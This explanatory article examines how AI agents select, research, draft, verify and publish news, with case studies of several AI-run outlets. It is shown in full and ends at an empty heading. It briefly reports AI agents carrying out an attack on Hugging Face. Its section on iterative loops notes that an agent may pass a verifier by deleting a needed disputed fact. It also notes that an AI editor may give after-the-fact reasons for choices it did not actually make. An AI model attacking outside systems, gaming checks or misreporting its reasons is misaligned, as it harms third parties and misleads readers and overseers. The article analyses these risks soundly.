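# Autonomy and editorial judgement in AI systems used in journalism

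## What do autonomy and editorial judgement mean in a newsroom?

An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps and tools to reach a given goal, checking results as it goes. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions. News organisations now use agents to find, check, write and sometimes publish news, and a few start-ups have built their whole production around them. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, describes such outlets as newsrooms run by autonomous agents.

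Autonomy here is the extent to which a system makes a given decision without a person approving or reversing it. Editorial judgement means deciding what to cover, what counts as proven, how to present the story fairly, and whether and when to publish. Journalists seldom separate these decisions, because one editor may make several at once, but the distinctions matter when software takes over some of them.

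### Three kinds of system

Publishers automated news writing well before agents existed. People now use "AI" for systems that work in very different ways, and the main difference between these systems is who decides the steps they follow.

In template automation, people fix every step beforehand. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began to automate its reports on company earnings. According to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, the research firm Zacks supplied the figures, the AP and the software company Automated Insights wrote the story structure in advance, and a program filled it in within seconds. Reporters had been producing about 300 such stories a quarter; the AP expected up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long. The first automated stories appeared in mid-July. The journalism site Poynter (2014) reported that people had checked all of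 them at that stage; the AP hoped to switch to spot checks later. By January 2015 output had passed 3,000 stories a quarter, according to Roush's *AP boosts its automated earnings story output* (2015). In Erin Madigan White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, the AP editor in charge attributed nearly all the remaining errors to a wrong number at the start of the process. This is the agency's own account, but it fits the design, because the program had no choices to make.

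A language model makes choices even when it answers a single prompt. If a reporter pastes the minutes of a council meeting into a chatbot and asks for 300 words, the model picks what to mention and what to put first. But the reporter chooses the document and decides what to do with the resulting text. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert describe this as a one-shot exchange in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary of a 2025 Oxford symposium. If the minutes are wrong, the story will be wrong too. Many chatbots can now search the web and split a question into parts, which makes them somewhat more like agents.

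An agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning, acting, checking the results and revising its plan in a loop. An agent assigned to cover last night's meeting works out the order of the job itself. It drafts a plan, fetches the agenda, the minutes and the recording, and compares them. If the minutes give a vote as six to three but the recording has five to four, a well-built agent changes its plan and looks for another record of the vote before rewriting the paragraph. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, stresses that at each step the agent needs evidence from its surroundings, such as the result of a search, to assess its progress. Builders can add checkpoints where the agent waits for a person, and a stopping rule such as a maximum number of rounds. The guide also warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

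Anthropic uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls systems that follow a path set by programmers "workflows". Some newsroom agents look more like workflows. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* describes a trial at a Belgian publisher in which one agent proposes subjects, others write, find pictures and run legal and factual checks, and a person then reviews and publishes the story. Each agent may have some freedom within its own task, but the tasks appear to follow a set order.

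Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no standard definition of an AI agent and compares those of two leading companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over how it does so. Read literally, OpenAI's wording would almost include the AP's template. The emphasis on control is more useful for news because it distinguishes a machine that makes choices from one that only runs unattended.

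### Gatekeeping and news values

Scholars studied editorial choice as a process of selection decades before anyone proposed giving the task to a language model. The social scientist Kurt Lewin observed that a news item travels through channels with "gates", each governed either by impartial rules or by a gatekeeper, a person or group with the power to say "in" or "out". David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964) applied the idea to a newsroom. White persuaded the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, whom he called Mr Gates, to keep every agency dispatch that reached his desk in the week of 6 to 13 February 1949. After finishing his pages each night, Mr Gates wrote on each rejected dispatch why he had turned it down, if he could remember. He used 1,297 of the approximately 12,400 column inches he received, or about one-tenth.

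Some of Mr Gates's reasons were personal. He turned down one dispatch with the note "He's too Red" and another because he did not care for suicide stories. White concluded that selection was highly subjective and rested on the editor's own experiences, attitudes and expectations. White's tallies suggest it was less subjective than that. Mr Gates rejected an item on its merits 423 times, and 910 times he was choosing among reports that he might otherwise have run. Most of those 910 rejections were due to space or the hour. A story good enough for the front page at eight in the evening could be rejected at eleven because the page was nearly full.

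Later work went further in that direction. Gieber (1956) described an ideal editor who uses skill and judgement to select news for readers' needs. But according to White's 1964 preface, the 16 Wisconsin wire editors Gieber studied were passive and took no truly critical look at what the agencies sent. Whitney (1982) cites a study by Gold and Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that depended on a single AP wire. Gold and Simmons ranked the categories of news by how much the wire supplied and by how much the papers printed. The papers' mix largely followed the wire's, with a coefficient of agreement between the two rankings of .915, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Dimmick (1974), in *The Gate Keeper*, noted that researchers had shifted their attention from the individual editor's bias to the organisation around him. One root of that shift was Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organisations teach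 reporters to follow house policy. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The roots of a sociology of news*, discuss it alongside White's study.

Gatekeeping is selection at every stage of production, and the person who makes the final selection may have less control than it seems. An AI agent that picks stories from a fixed list of feeds, under rules that somebody else wrote, is in a similar position to Mr Gates.

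The gatekeeper applies news values, knowingly or by habit. These are the qualities that lead journalists to treat one event as news and pass over another. Common ones are the number of people an event affects, how near and how recent it is, conflict, surprise, and the presence of well-known people. Mr Gates never wrote out such a list, but one can be inferred from his notes. He marked items as trivial, too regional or too far away, and he told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way". Newsworthiness is the degree to which an event deserves coverage for a particular audience, so a story about an event too far away for his readers may have led a paper in another state. News values can also favour different stories, and a list of them does not settle which value should take priority. People disagree about whether a machine can weigh them well.

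### Nine decisions behind one story

White studied one kind of decision, whether to run a dispatch or reject it. Editorial judgement covers much more. Suppose a small town's council meets on a Tuesday evening with fourteen items on the agenda. At item eleven, after two minutes' debate, it votes to lease the old library to a developer for 99 years at a token rent. During public questions, a resident claims that the council leader's brother-in-law works for the developer. From that meeting until the newsroom has finished with the story, a person or a system has to make nine decisions.

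1. Subject. The longest debate of the evening concerned a prize for front gardens. Someone has to notice that the two-minute item is the story.
2. Sources. The minutes, the recording, the officers' report, the company register, the resident, the leader and the developer are all possible sources. A story that draws only on documents will miss whatever nobody wrote down.
3. Credibility. The minutes and the recording disagree about the vote. The resident fought the same developer over a car park last year, which is a reason for caution and does not make her wrong.
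4. Sufficiency of proof. The recording is enough to print the vote. One remark from the public benches is not enough to print that the leader's family stands to gain.
5. Framing. "New life for old library" and "Council leases library by a single vote" could both stand above the same accurate facts.
6. Fairness and harm. The leader should have a chance to reply. The brother-in-law holds no office, and his name in a headline could hurt a man who had no part in the vote.
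7. Release. The paper can publish the vote tonight and hold the family connection until the leader answers, or it can hold everything.
8. Prominence. The story could go out as an alert to phones, lead the home page, or fill one paragraph of a council round-up.
9. Correction. Two days later the developer produces a clause under which the rent rises after the first year. Someone must choose between amending the text, adding a note and withdrawing the story.

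The decisions do not always come in this order, and they affect one another. A claim that could do more harm needs more proof, and weak proof may delay release. AI systems also differ widely in which of these decisions they make. The AP's template made none of the nine while it ran, because people had already chosen the subject, the source and the framing for thousands of stories at once. A chatbot given the minutes chooses the framing and perhaps, by picking an item to lead with, the subject.

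### Why a newsroom has no single level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels, from least to most autonomous, by the role left to the user. An operator runs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is involved only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs permission for a consequential step. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

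*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. According to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), Parasuraman and colleagues later extended that scale across four functional types of human-machine interaction. Their extension is the better precedent for journalism because it allows a system to be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

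The five levels leave several things out when applied to news. The Mediahuis trial would probably be at the approver level, since a person makes the final decision to publish, but that label doesn't show that an agent proposed the subject. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, and allow that user to be another AI system. If a commissioning agent orders a story from a writing agent, the writing agent could consult its "user" repeatedly without any journalist knowing. The scale also barely accounts for rules that a person sets beforehand or powers that a person uses afterwards. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026) reports on an Italian site whose agents publish without prior human review, while its publisher writes the rules and alone decides on corrections and withdrawals. The scale also leaves out the people a story can hurt, such as the brother-in-law,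 because they are not users.

Taking the decisions one at a time is more informative, with four questions for each: who set the goal, who chose, who could stop it, and who is accountable for it. Simon and colleagues report a similar suggestion from participants at the Oxford symposium, who proposed treating autonomy as an adjustable set of permissions, with some classes of decision reserved for people. The table applies the first three questions to the council story as an imagined local site might handle it. The site's agent works overnight. A separate AI step, the verifier, scores each draft and can block it. Any draft that scores above a publication threshold goes live.

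| Decision | Who set the goal or rule? | Who chose? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Editor, in a list of topics | Agent | Nobody before publication |
| Sources | Editor: official records first | Agent | Nobody before publication |
| Credibility | Nobody; no rule covered minutes that conflict with a recording | Agent, which relied on the recording | Verifier |
| Sufficiency of proof | Editor: two independent sources for an allegation | Agent, which left the family claim out | Verifier |
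| Framing | Editor, in a style guide | Agent | Nobody; the verifier checks facts only |
| Fairness and harm | Editor: no names of private individuals | Agent, within that ban | Verifier, for names only |
| Release | Editor, who set the threshold | Software, once the score was high enough | Duty editor, who was asleep |
| Prominence | Editor | Editor, the next morning | Editor |
| Correction | Publisher, in a corrections policy | Editor | Publisher |

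In this example, the publisher is responsible for the story in every row, including for the framing, which no person saw before readers did. The site is autonomous in framing the story but not in handling corrections. Applying the rules in the second column also takes judgement. An editor who requires two independent sources has decided a whole class of cases in advance, but the agent must still work out whether two reports are independent or one copied the other.

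The answers can also change while the software stays the same. If the editor starts to read each draft before it appears, a person decides what is released instead of the threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of agents at work to argue more generally that autonomy belongs to a deployment and is shaped by the model, the user and the product together. Anthropic also acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in its data may have its work reviewed by a person at a later stage, which the company cannot see. An outside observer of a news site has the opposite difficulty, because they can see the published page but not how closely anyone read it beforehand.

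People can also keep the power to stop a system in different ways, either by approving each action or by watching and stepping in when needed. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from the first approach to the second. That can work for code, which programmers can test before release. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, as it does with a claim about a councillor's family. If an editor steps in after publication, the page can be changed, but readers will already have seen the original.

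## How does a news agent turn source material into a published story?

A news agent collects documents, groups those about the same event, scores the events, researches the ones that score well, then writes a draft and checks it. If the draft passes, software publishes it or sends it to an editor. Systems arrange these steps differently, but in all of them people make choices about each step before the agent starts.

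Moj Kraj, a Croatian service whose name means "my area", follows more than 2,000 sources, covers over 124 localities and produces about 100 drafts a day, of which it publishes 20 to 30. The software engineer Tihomir Jauk founded it to cover small communities that larger outlets neglect. He described the service in an interview for Kahn's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026), a feature for the Reuters Institute. Arab48 and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, give the same figures in their summaries of the feature, but this is not independent confirmation because both rely on the same interview. Abu-Fadel also notes that the feature did not include an audit of the outlets' accuracy.

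### From feeds to events

The first step is ingestion, in which a program fetches new material and turns it into text that a model can process. The material may be a web page, a scanned agenda, a recording or a feed, which is a machine-readable list of a site's latest items. Moj Kraj collects material from the websites of municipalities and public bodies, notices from utility companies, and traffic and weather announcements. Tucson Daily Brief, a local site in Arizona, records council meetings from their live streams and transcribes them, according to Arab48. If the transcription program writes "fifteen" where a councillor said "fifty", every later step will use the wrong number, and checking the draft against the transcript will not reveal the error.

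The main human choice here is the source list. A gap in it will remain unless the agent is allowed to search more widely later. Moj Kraj has about 16 sources per locality, so it can follow a water company's notices that no reporter would have time to read every day. But the sources Arab48 lists are all institutions, so a resident's complaint will reach the system only if one of them publishes it. Moj Kraj also checks each source's terms of use, privacy policy and attribution requirements before processing its material, so a legal condition could exclude an item before anyone has considered whether it is news.

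Some systems filter incoming material. In *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) describe TeleFlash, a prototype they built at the University of Helsinki after interviewing 12 journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. At six each morning it collected the previous day's posts from more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram. To monitor news about Finland, it kept posts that matched any of six search patterns for words such as "Finland" and "Finnish" in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Journalists could edit the patterns without knowing how to program. The filter is easy to understand but crude. A post that named a Finnish town without naming the country might never have reached the language model.

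The system then identifies which items concern the same event. A common method is to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can then measure how similar two lists are, often by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. If a new item is close enough to a stored event, the system adds it to that event. Otherwise, it creates a new event.

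Somebody has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as covering the same event. In the example of the council that leases out its old library, this month's minutes share most of their wording with last month's, so a loose setting could merge two meetings. A strict setting could treat the minutes and the developer's press release as separate events, because the council describes disposing of an asset and the developer describes a new cultural quarter. Dates and names help correct both mistakes.

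To detect what is new, the agent has to compare individual claims. If the agenda had already given the 99-year term, only the vote is new on Tuesday night. An editor or developer also has to decide in advance whether a small change, such as a revised rent figure, calls for a new story, an update or nothing.

*Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (Banafea, 2026) describes a design centred on this grouping step. The design comes from World Pulse Now, a live system that organises other outlets' reporting. Scheduled programs check each incoming article and put it into a standard form, and a language model interprets its content. The system then compares the article with earlier ones by meaning, date and how closely the sources agree. Once enough related articles accumulate, it creates a "story", a lasting record that includes those articles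 and adds later ones as they arrive. As the record grows, the system revises what it publishes about the event. People set the goals, constraints and parameters, but they do not pick individual headlines, summaries or rankings.

The design also includes what Banafea calls computational investigation. The system compares different outlets' claims about an event and how those claims change over time, but it gathers no new evidence. It assigns a claim higher confidence when independent sources agree on it. This is reasonable if the sources are independent, but seven outlets reprinting one agency dispatch provide no more confirmation than the dispatch alone. The paper gives no method for detecting such copies.

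Banafea's paper offers a design and one example of its use, with very little evidence that the design works well. The case study follows one story, whose subject Banafea does not name, from 18 to 20 January 2026. The system linked 12 articles from seven news organisations, although the daily counts in the paper's table add up to 13. Banafea does not report how many articles the system missed or grouped wrongly, or compare its grouping with an editor's or other software's. The case shows that the system can form a group of related articles and keep adding to it, but Banafea did not test whether the groups are right or the summaries accurate.

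### Selecting and researching a story

Scoring determines which events get a story. In the simplest version, people choose criteria and give each a weight. For example, a system might score council items from 0 to 10 for length of debate and for public money at stake. A prize for front gardens might get 9 for debate and 1 for money, and a library lease 1 and 9. With equal weights, they tie at 10. If an editor doubles the weight for money, the lease scores 19 and the prize 11. The person who set the weights has made most of the editorial decision, because the software only does the addition.

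Builders can also describe what they want in words and let a language model weigh the criteria. The instructions for TeleFlash asked for government decisions, economic developments and security matters, and excluded cultural events, humour and human interest stories. Mr Gates, who liked human interest stories, would have written different instructions. Maltezos and colleagues also asked the model to judge whether each post was worth reporting. They found that the quality of its choices could vary and that they could not monitor the reasoning behind them. A written instruction can cover unforeseen cases, but a set of weights is much easier for an editor to inspect.

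Daily News, an American company that helps people start local publications with AI-written articles, scores articles on newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, it does this after publication. Scores given then may help someone find a bad article or improve the next one, but they cannot prevent the article's first readers from seeing it.

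Once the system has selected an event, the agent researches it in a loop, adding questions as earlier answers raise them. For the library lease, it would start with the vote, the rent and the ownership of the developer. If the company register showed that another firm owned the developer, the agent would research that firm too. This could continue indefinitely, so people have to limit the number of rounds. They also decide which tools the agent may use, which sources take priority and how much evidence is enough.

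Ryan Merket, founder of the American site RuntimeWire, gave its system a transcript of a conference presentation that contained a significant disclosure. Kahn reports that the system checked it against the speakers, official materials and records of earlier incidents, and that the first version of the story appeared about six minutes later. Merket said the site holds a story if the evidence is thin, or if the system cannot verify an account or attribute a central fact. An agent can apply the attribution rule fairly mechanically by looking for a named source, but it has to judge each time whether evidence is "thin", even though a person wrote the rule.

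### Drafts, verifiers and the threshold

The model writes the draft from the research notes, a style guide and instructions on length and order. Some designs also require it to give a source for each statement. TeleFlash put the number of the original Telegram message beside each point in its summaries and turned the numbers into links. The journalists had insisted on this in interviews because they wanted to check the context themselves before publishing anything.

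Such links make checking faster but do not make the text correct. During the TeleFlash pilot, a report covered two posts about the same person but implied that they were about different people. Correct links would not have prevented this error, because the report misrepresented how the posts were related. A reader who followed only one link might not have noticed it.

A verifier then checks the draft against the collected sources, the results of a new search or a set of rules. Ordinary code can enforce a rule that every figure in the draft must appear in a source. A rule against misleading framing needs a language model to interpret it, and the model may do so badly. Some rules may come from a published document, such as the editorial charter that the Italian site Redazione Zero has its agents follow.

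People choose what the verifier checks and whether the system discards a failed draft, returns it to the writing agent or passes it to an editor. They also choose which material the verifier can access. If it has only the sources that the writing agent collected, it can catch a misquotation but not a missing document that would change the story.

Many systems reduce the result to a score and compare it with a publication threshold. According to Arab48, Moj Kraj scores its drafts on accuracy, language, tone and neutrality, and rejects any that get less than 80% for neutrality. This is stricter than requiring an average of 80%, because a draft with 100% for accuracy, language and tone but 60% for neutrality would average 90% and still be rejected.

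A neutrality score of 80% shows how well a draft meets criteria that somebody wrote, not how much of it is neutral. If those criteria covered only loaded words, a story that left out the council leader's reply could score very well.

Moj Kraj's checks stop 70 to 80 of every 100 drafts. The remaining 20 to 30 give each of the 124 localities about one story every four to six days. But a high rejection rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because discarding three-quarters of all drafts at random would, on average, leave the share of wrong ones unchanged. To find out how well the threshold works, someone would have to check samples of both the published stories and the rejected drafts.

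### How much can a verifier remove?

As an invented example, suppose a system writes 100 drafts, 10 of which are wrong. Its verifier blocks 80% of the wrong drafts and mistakenly blocks 10% of the sound ones, so it stops 8 wrong drafts and 9 sound ones. The site publishes the other 83, of which 2 (2.4%) are wrong.

In general, let *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong drafts that the verifier blocks, and *f* the share of sound drafts that it blocks by mistake. The share of published stories that are wrong is then

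*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The effect of adding another verifier with the same rates depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. The figures in the table are averages over many batches of 100 drafts, so some include fractions of a story.

| Checks | Wrong stories published | Sound stories published | Share of published stories that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
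| One verifier | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |
| Two verifiers with independent errors | 0.4 | 72.9 | 0.5% |
| Two verifiers that miss the same wrong drafts | 2 | 72.9 | 2.7% |

An independent second verifier catches 80% of the wrong drafts that got past the first, so the share of wrong stories falls to about 0.5%. If it misses the same errors as the first, it removes no wrong stories but still blocks a tenth of the sound ones. The site then loses eight good stories, and the share of wrong stories rises slightly, to about 2.7%.

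Verifiers are likely to share errors when they use the same model, instructions or evidence. Using different models helps with only some of these errors. If the official minutes misstate the result of a vote and both verifiers have only the minutes, they will both approve the wrong result, even if their models come from different companies. Giving one verifier a recording of the meeting would probably help more than changing its model.

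The share of published stories that are wrong also depends on the quality of the drafts. If 30 of the 100 drafts were wrong, the single verifier would let through 6 wrong stories and 63 sound ones, so 8.7% of the published stories would be wrong. A site that tested its verifier on weather notices should therefore expect a worse result when it moves to planning disputes, even if the verifier blocks the same proportion of errors. The verifier may well block a smaller proportion, because errors in a planning story are harder to find.

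Raising the threshold blocks more wrong drafts but also more sound ones. Suppose a stricter setting blocks 90% of wrong drafts and 30% of sound ones. The site then publishes 1 wrong story and 63 sound ones, an error rate of 1.6%, but loses 18 more sound stories than at the old setting. That could be worthwhile for an allegation against a named person but not for notices about roadworks, a difference that a single threshold can't reflect.

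### Logs and corrections

A log lets a newsroom trace an error after publication. A useful log keeps the version of each source document, the searches, the drafts, the scores, the threshold in force and the instructions to the model. An editor can then tell whether a wrong rent figure came from the officers' report, the transcription or the draft. Without the log, the newsroom can correct the story but will not know whether the same fault affected others. The people who build the system decide what it logs and how long it keeps them, often before they know which details will matter.

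New information can also enter the same way as the original material. When the developer in the library story produces the clause about the rising rent, an ingestion program could collect it and attach it to the existing story. Banafea's design suits this well because the system keeps lasting records and adjusts its account of an event as new reports arrive. The system could also use those records to find other articles that repeated the old claim.

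A system that rewrites its summary whenever a new report arrives can remove a mistake without notifying the people who read it. The newsroom needs a rule on which changes count as updates and which as corrections. Comparing two documents doesn't settle this, because a new figure may mean that the facts have changed or that the site originally got them wrong.

### Four ways to put the system together

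Systems with quite different architectures can follow the same steps. In the simplest, one agent running on a single model does all the work, from research to the final check. The agent can draw on the whole case while it writes, but it may also carry a misreading from one step to the next. For example, an agent that mistakes the council leader for the developer during research may miss the error when it checks its own draft.

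A fixed chain runs its steps in an order set by programmers. TeleFlash always collected, filtered, summarised and delivered the news in that order. World Pulse Now is also a fixed chain, despite the word "autonomous" in its paper's title. Banafea writes that each model in it has a well-defined function "rather than acting autonomously". No person picks the headlines, but in Anthropic's terms the system is a workflow. A chain is easier to test than a free-running agent because engineers can examine the output of each step, but it is less able to respond when a story needs a step that nobody planned.

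Other systems use several agents with separate roles. The Mediahuis trial works this way, and one of its agents may scan feeds from parliament, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the US-based Aspen Institute. Each agent can have its own instructions and powers, so a legal agent might be able to block a story but not rewrite it. These systems are weakest where one agent hands work to another. If the research agent finds reason to doubt the minutes but passes on only the vote, the writing agent will present the vote as settled.

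In an iterative loop, the verifier returns a failed draft to the writing agent with the reasons it failed. The agent revises the draft, perhaps after more research, and resubmits it until the draft passes or the attempts run out. This can save a good story that has one bad paragraph. But the agent may also pass verification in ways that do not help the reader, such as by deleting a disputed fact that the story needs.

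Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the verifier will miss an error at least once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a draft keeps the same error through three versions, and that the verifier has a 20% chance of missing it each time. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Limiting the number of attempts, or sending a draft to an editor after its second failure, therefore affects accuracy as well as cost.

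Real systems often combine these arrangements. A site might use a fixed chain to collect and group documents, an agent to research them and a loop between the writing agent and a verifier. Researchers have compared some architectures in a controlled experiment, which is a better guide than the number of agents. People must also write instructions for each additional part, set its limits and investigate its failures. Ezra Eeman, who leads an AI initiative at the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, has said that newsroom AI tools in general also still need prompting, checking and editing, and that in many cases they add steps to the workflow instead of removing them (Gupta, *AI at work*, 2026).

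## How autonomous are the newsrooms said to be run by agents?

Some of these newsrooms publish stories that no person has chosen or read. But a person found their best-known story, judged it to be news and gave it to the software. Human involvement differs widely between outlets, and sometimes between stories on the same site.

Jindex, a database of AI projects in news built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 AI-native newsrooms worldwide, according to Kahn. That figure is probably a rough count of operations rather than individual titles, since two American networks alone, Daily News with 45 titles and SignalNews with 182 sites, would bring the total to 227.

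### RuntimeWire's scoop

Ryan Merket, a technology entrepreneur, launched RuntimeWire in May 2026. In *How I Built RuntimeWire*, Merket (2026) calls it a "mostly-autonomous" newsroom run by one person. He says the software reads a stream of news about start-ups and AI, decides what matters, writes it up, and then turns the result into videos, podcast episodes and an email recap.

In August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, about an attack its own AI agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company disclosed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference, but it published the news before the reporters in the room did. By WIRED's own account, RuntimeWire was more than three hours ahead of it. Because WIRED is a competitor acknowledging that it was slower, its account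 is better evidence than most of what is known about RuntimeWire.

Merket told Gizmodo that he was scrolling through the social network X when he saw a photo from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that included a QR code for the conference's live captions. He said he captured a transcript from the caption stream and submitted it to his system, which researched, drafted, edited and checked the story. According to Kahn, Merket also judged that the disclosure was newsworthy.

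Merket chose the subject and supplied the main source. He saw that a code in the corner of a photo would give him the words that reporters in Las Vegas were hearing, and he told WIRED that he hurried because he knew some of them wanted the same story. The six minutes between his submission and the first version measure only how fast the software worked after he had found the news.

It is less clear who made the final decisions about the text. Arab48 writes that Merket decided to publish, while Kahn reports only that he considered the public record strong enough. WIRED found a typo in the line below the headline. It also thought the angle strange, because the story focused on the agents rebuilding a message board rather than on their creating one originally. Merket either read the draft and accepted these things or did not read it closely. In both cases, the software probably chose the angle.

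### RuntimeWire's other stories

The Black Hat story was an exception. Merket's tools usually find stories themselves, in court databases, company filings, web forums, social media and other outlets' reporting, according to WIRED. Merket usually reads a story before it appears. But if the agents find few legal risks in it, an AI editor publishes it, and he reads it afterwards.

Nobody has published figures on how often this happens. Ingram writes in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* that many of the articles go out automatically or with minimal oversight. Forward Future, a newsletter that takes a favourable view of the project, describes many of the nearly 2,000 articles as having had no human intervention at all. These descriptions are compatible with Merket "usually" reading stories first. If he read 1,400 of 2,000 in advance, 600 would still have gone out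 unread. Merket says he works 14 to 16 hours a day, which is enough time to read all of the roughly 20 daily stories but probably not to check them all.

The rule about legal risk gives the software more autonomy than it might seem to, because the agents decide whether a person sees a story first. This makes Merket an approver on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues. The rule can miss factual errors, since a report that names the wrong investor in a funding round may carry little legal risk. And if the agents underestimate a story's legal risk, they also skip the review that might have caught that mistake.

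Merket keeps control of what happens after publication. By August he had issued three corrections. He also told WIRED that his agents had found some real scoops about start-ups by searching company websites, and that he had retracted the stories when the companies asked him to. The stories were accurate, but he withdrew them as a favour from one founder to another. The agents had found news that somebody wanted to keep quiet, which is a large part of a reporter's job. Few news editors would accept Merket's reason for withdrawing it, so human control over a decision does not ensure that it will be made for editorial reasons.

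Merket says he contacts the companies and individuals in his stories for comment before publication. An automated system can easily send such a request within six minutes, but few people would answer that quickly. If the story appears before they answer, they have been notified but have had little chance to reply.

### Redazione Zero

The Italian general-news site Redazione Zero comes closer to being run by agents. Kahn reports that two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, independently gather news every morning. Automated checks filter what the agents find. The system selects and writes the stories, and separate verifiers can block an article. Emilio Salmeri, the software developer who publishes the site, does not select, review or approve anything before it appears.

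Salmeri acts mainly through the site's charter, which bans crime and court reporting, medical advice, information about doses, and anything that makes minors identifiable. The agents normally need two independent sources for each story, according to Arab48. Readers can challenge an article and should get an answer within 48 hours. Salmeri decides whether to correct the article, withdraw it or reject the complaint.

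Salmeri told Kahn that the charter's hardest rules are where his own responsibility is greatest. Those rules also exclude many of the stories in which editorial judgement is most difficult. Whoever reports on a trial may have to weigh the defendant's reputation against the public's interest in the case, and know what the law allows before a verdict. Redazione Zero's agents don't face these decisions because they are not allowed to cover trials. They do have real freedom, but only over news where a bad decision would usually do less damage.

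Within that part, the system decides a great deal. The charter does not settle whether a rail strike is more important than a pension reform on a given day. An AI editor explains the choices in a daily column, which most newspapers don't offer, but the column is weak evidence of why the system chose as it did. The editor writes it after other agents have made the selection, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for a choice without access to what determined it. Mr Gates's notes on his rejected dispatches had a similar limitation.

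Abu-Fadel reports that the site has published four corrections, one over a misinterpreted fact-check. Salmeri calls the project experimental and says he is still trying to understand how well it can work.

### One company, two kinds of newspaper

At Daily News, the same software can have very different degrees of autonomy. Its founder, Paul Allen, who also co-founded Ancestry.com, started Citizen Portal in 2023 to collect and analyse government documents and transcripts of public meetings. In October 2026 he launched Daily News, whose articles draw on that material. By December, 34 of its 45 titles had a human editor, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The other 11 were labelled "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet."

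The 11 automated editions have no local editor because the company has not yet found or appointed one, whereas Redazione Zero has no human approval by design. Allen said 210 people had applied to edit a paper in their home town. An editor pays at least 299 dollars a month for the service and, once subscriptions have covered that fee, gives the platform half of any further revenue. How autonomous these editions are may therefore depend on whether somebody in each town wants to pay to edit its paper.

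Papers with editors can also differ in how much they leave to the agents, since editors may make as many or as few decisions as they like. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, runs the papers in San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. He spends four to six hours a day working with the company's agents by text or voice, which is 80 minutes to two hours per city if he divides the time equally. Another editor could pay the fee and leave nearly everything to the software, and that paper would also count among the 34.

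The automated editions draw on Citizen Portal, so, like Moj Kraj, they depend on what institutions record. One of them could well find the two-minute library item in a transcript, but it would have trouble finding out about the brother-in-law if nobody had mentioned him during public questions.

### Tucson Daily Brief and Journal Métro

Tucson Daily Brief, founded by the veteran technology journalist Nicholas De Leon, automatically publishes routine items that it gathers from other outlets' feeds. But for town hall meetings, an AI system that De Leon calls a "live AI reporter" writes a draft, and he edits and fact-checks every one, according to Abu-Fadel. The Russian site 72news reports that he also uses AI for a two-minute podcast in a copy of his own voice and for a Spanish-language TikTok channel with a virtual presenter.

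De Leon estimates that the council drafts are about 90% ready for publication. That could mean he changes a tenth of the words or that a tenth of the work remains, but neither measures how serious the remaining problems are. If the draft on the library lease has 300 words and only "unanimously" is wrong, the draft is more than 99% ready by word count, but it still should not be published.

De Leon and Merket both let some stories run without review, but their methods for selecting those stories differ. De Leon has decided in advance to review all council coverage, even items that look dull. At RuntimeWire, the agents assess each story for risk. This can catch a risky story from a usually harmless source, which De Leon's rule would miss, but only if the agents recognise the risk.

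In Montreal, an entrepreneur revived the bankrupt title *Journal Métro* and hired one editor, Olivier Robichaud. According to 72news, AI systems draft the routine news so that Robichaud can concentrate on more complex local subjects. Abu-Fadel reports that he verifies each AI draft before publication. The software therefore has no autonomy over publication, though it may still influence what the paper covers, because a single editor is likely to choose among the drafts in front of him. *Journal Métro* is an AI-native newsroom only in the sense that its production depends on AI.

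### High output and little information

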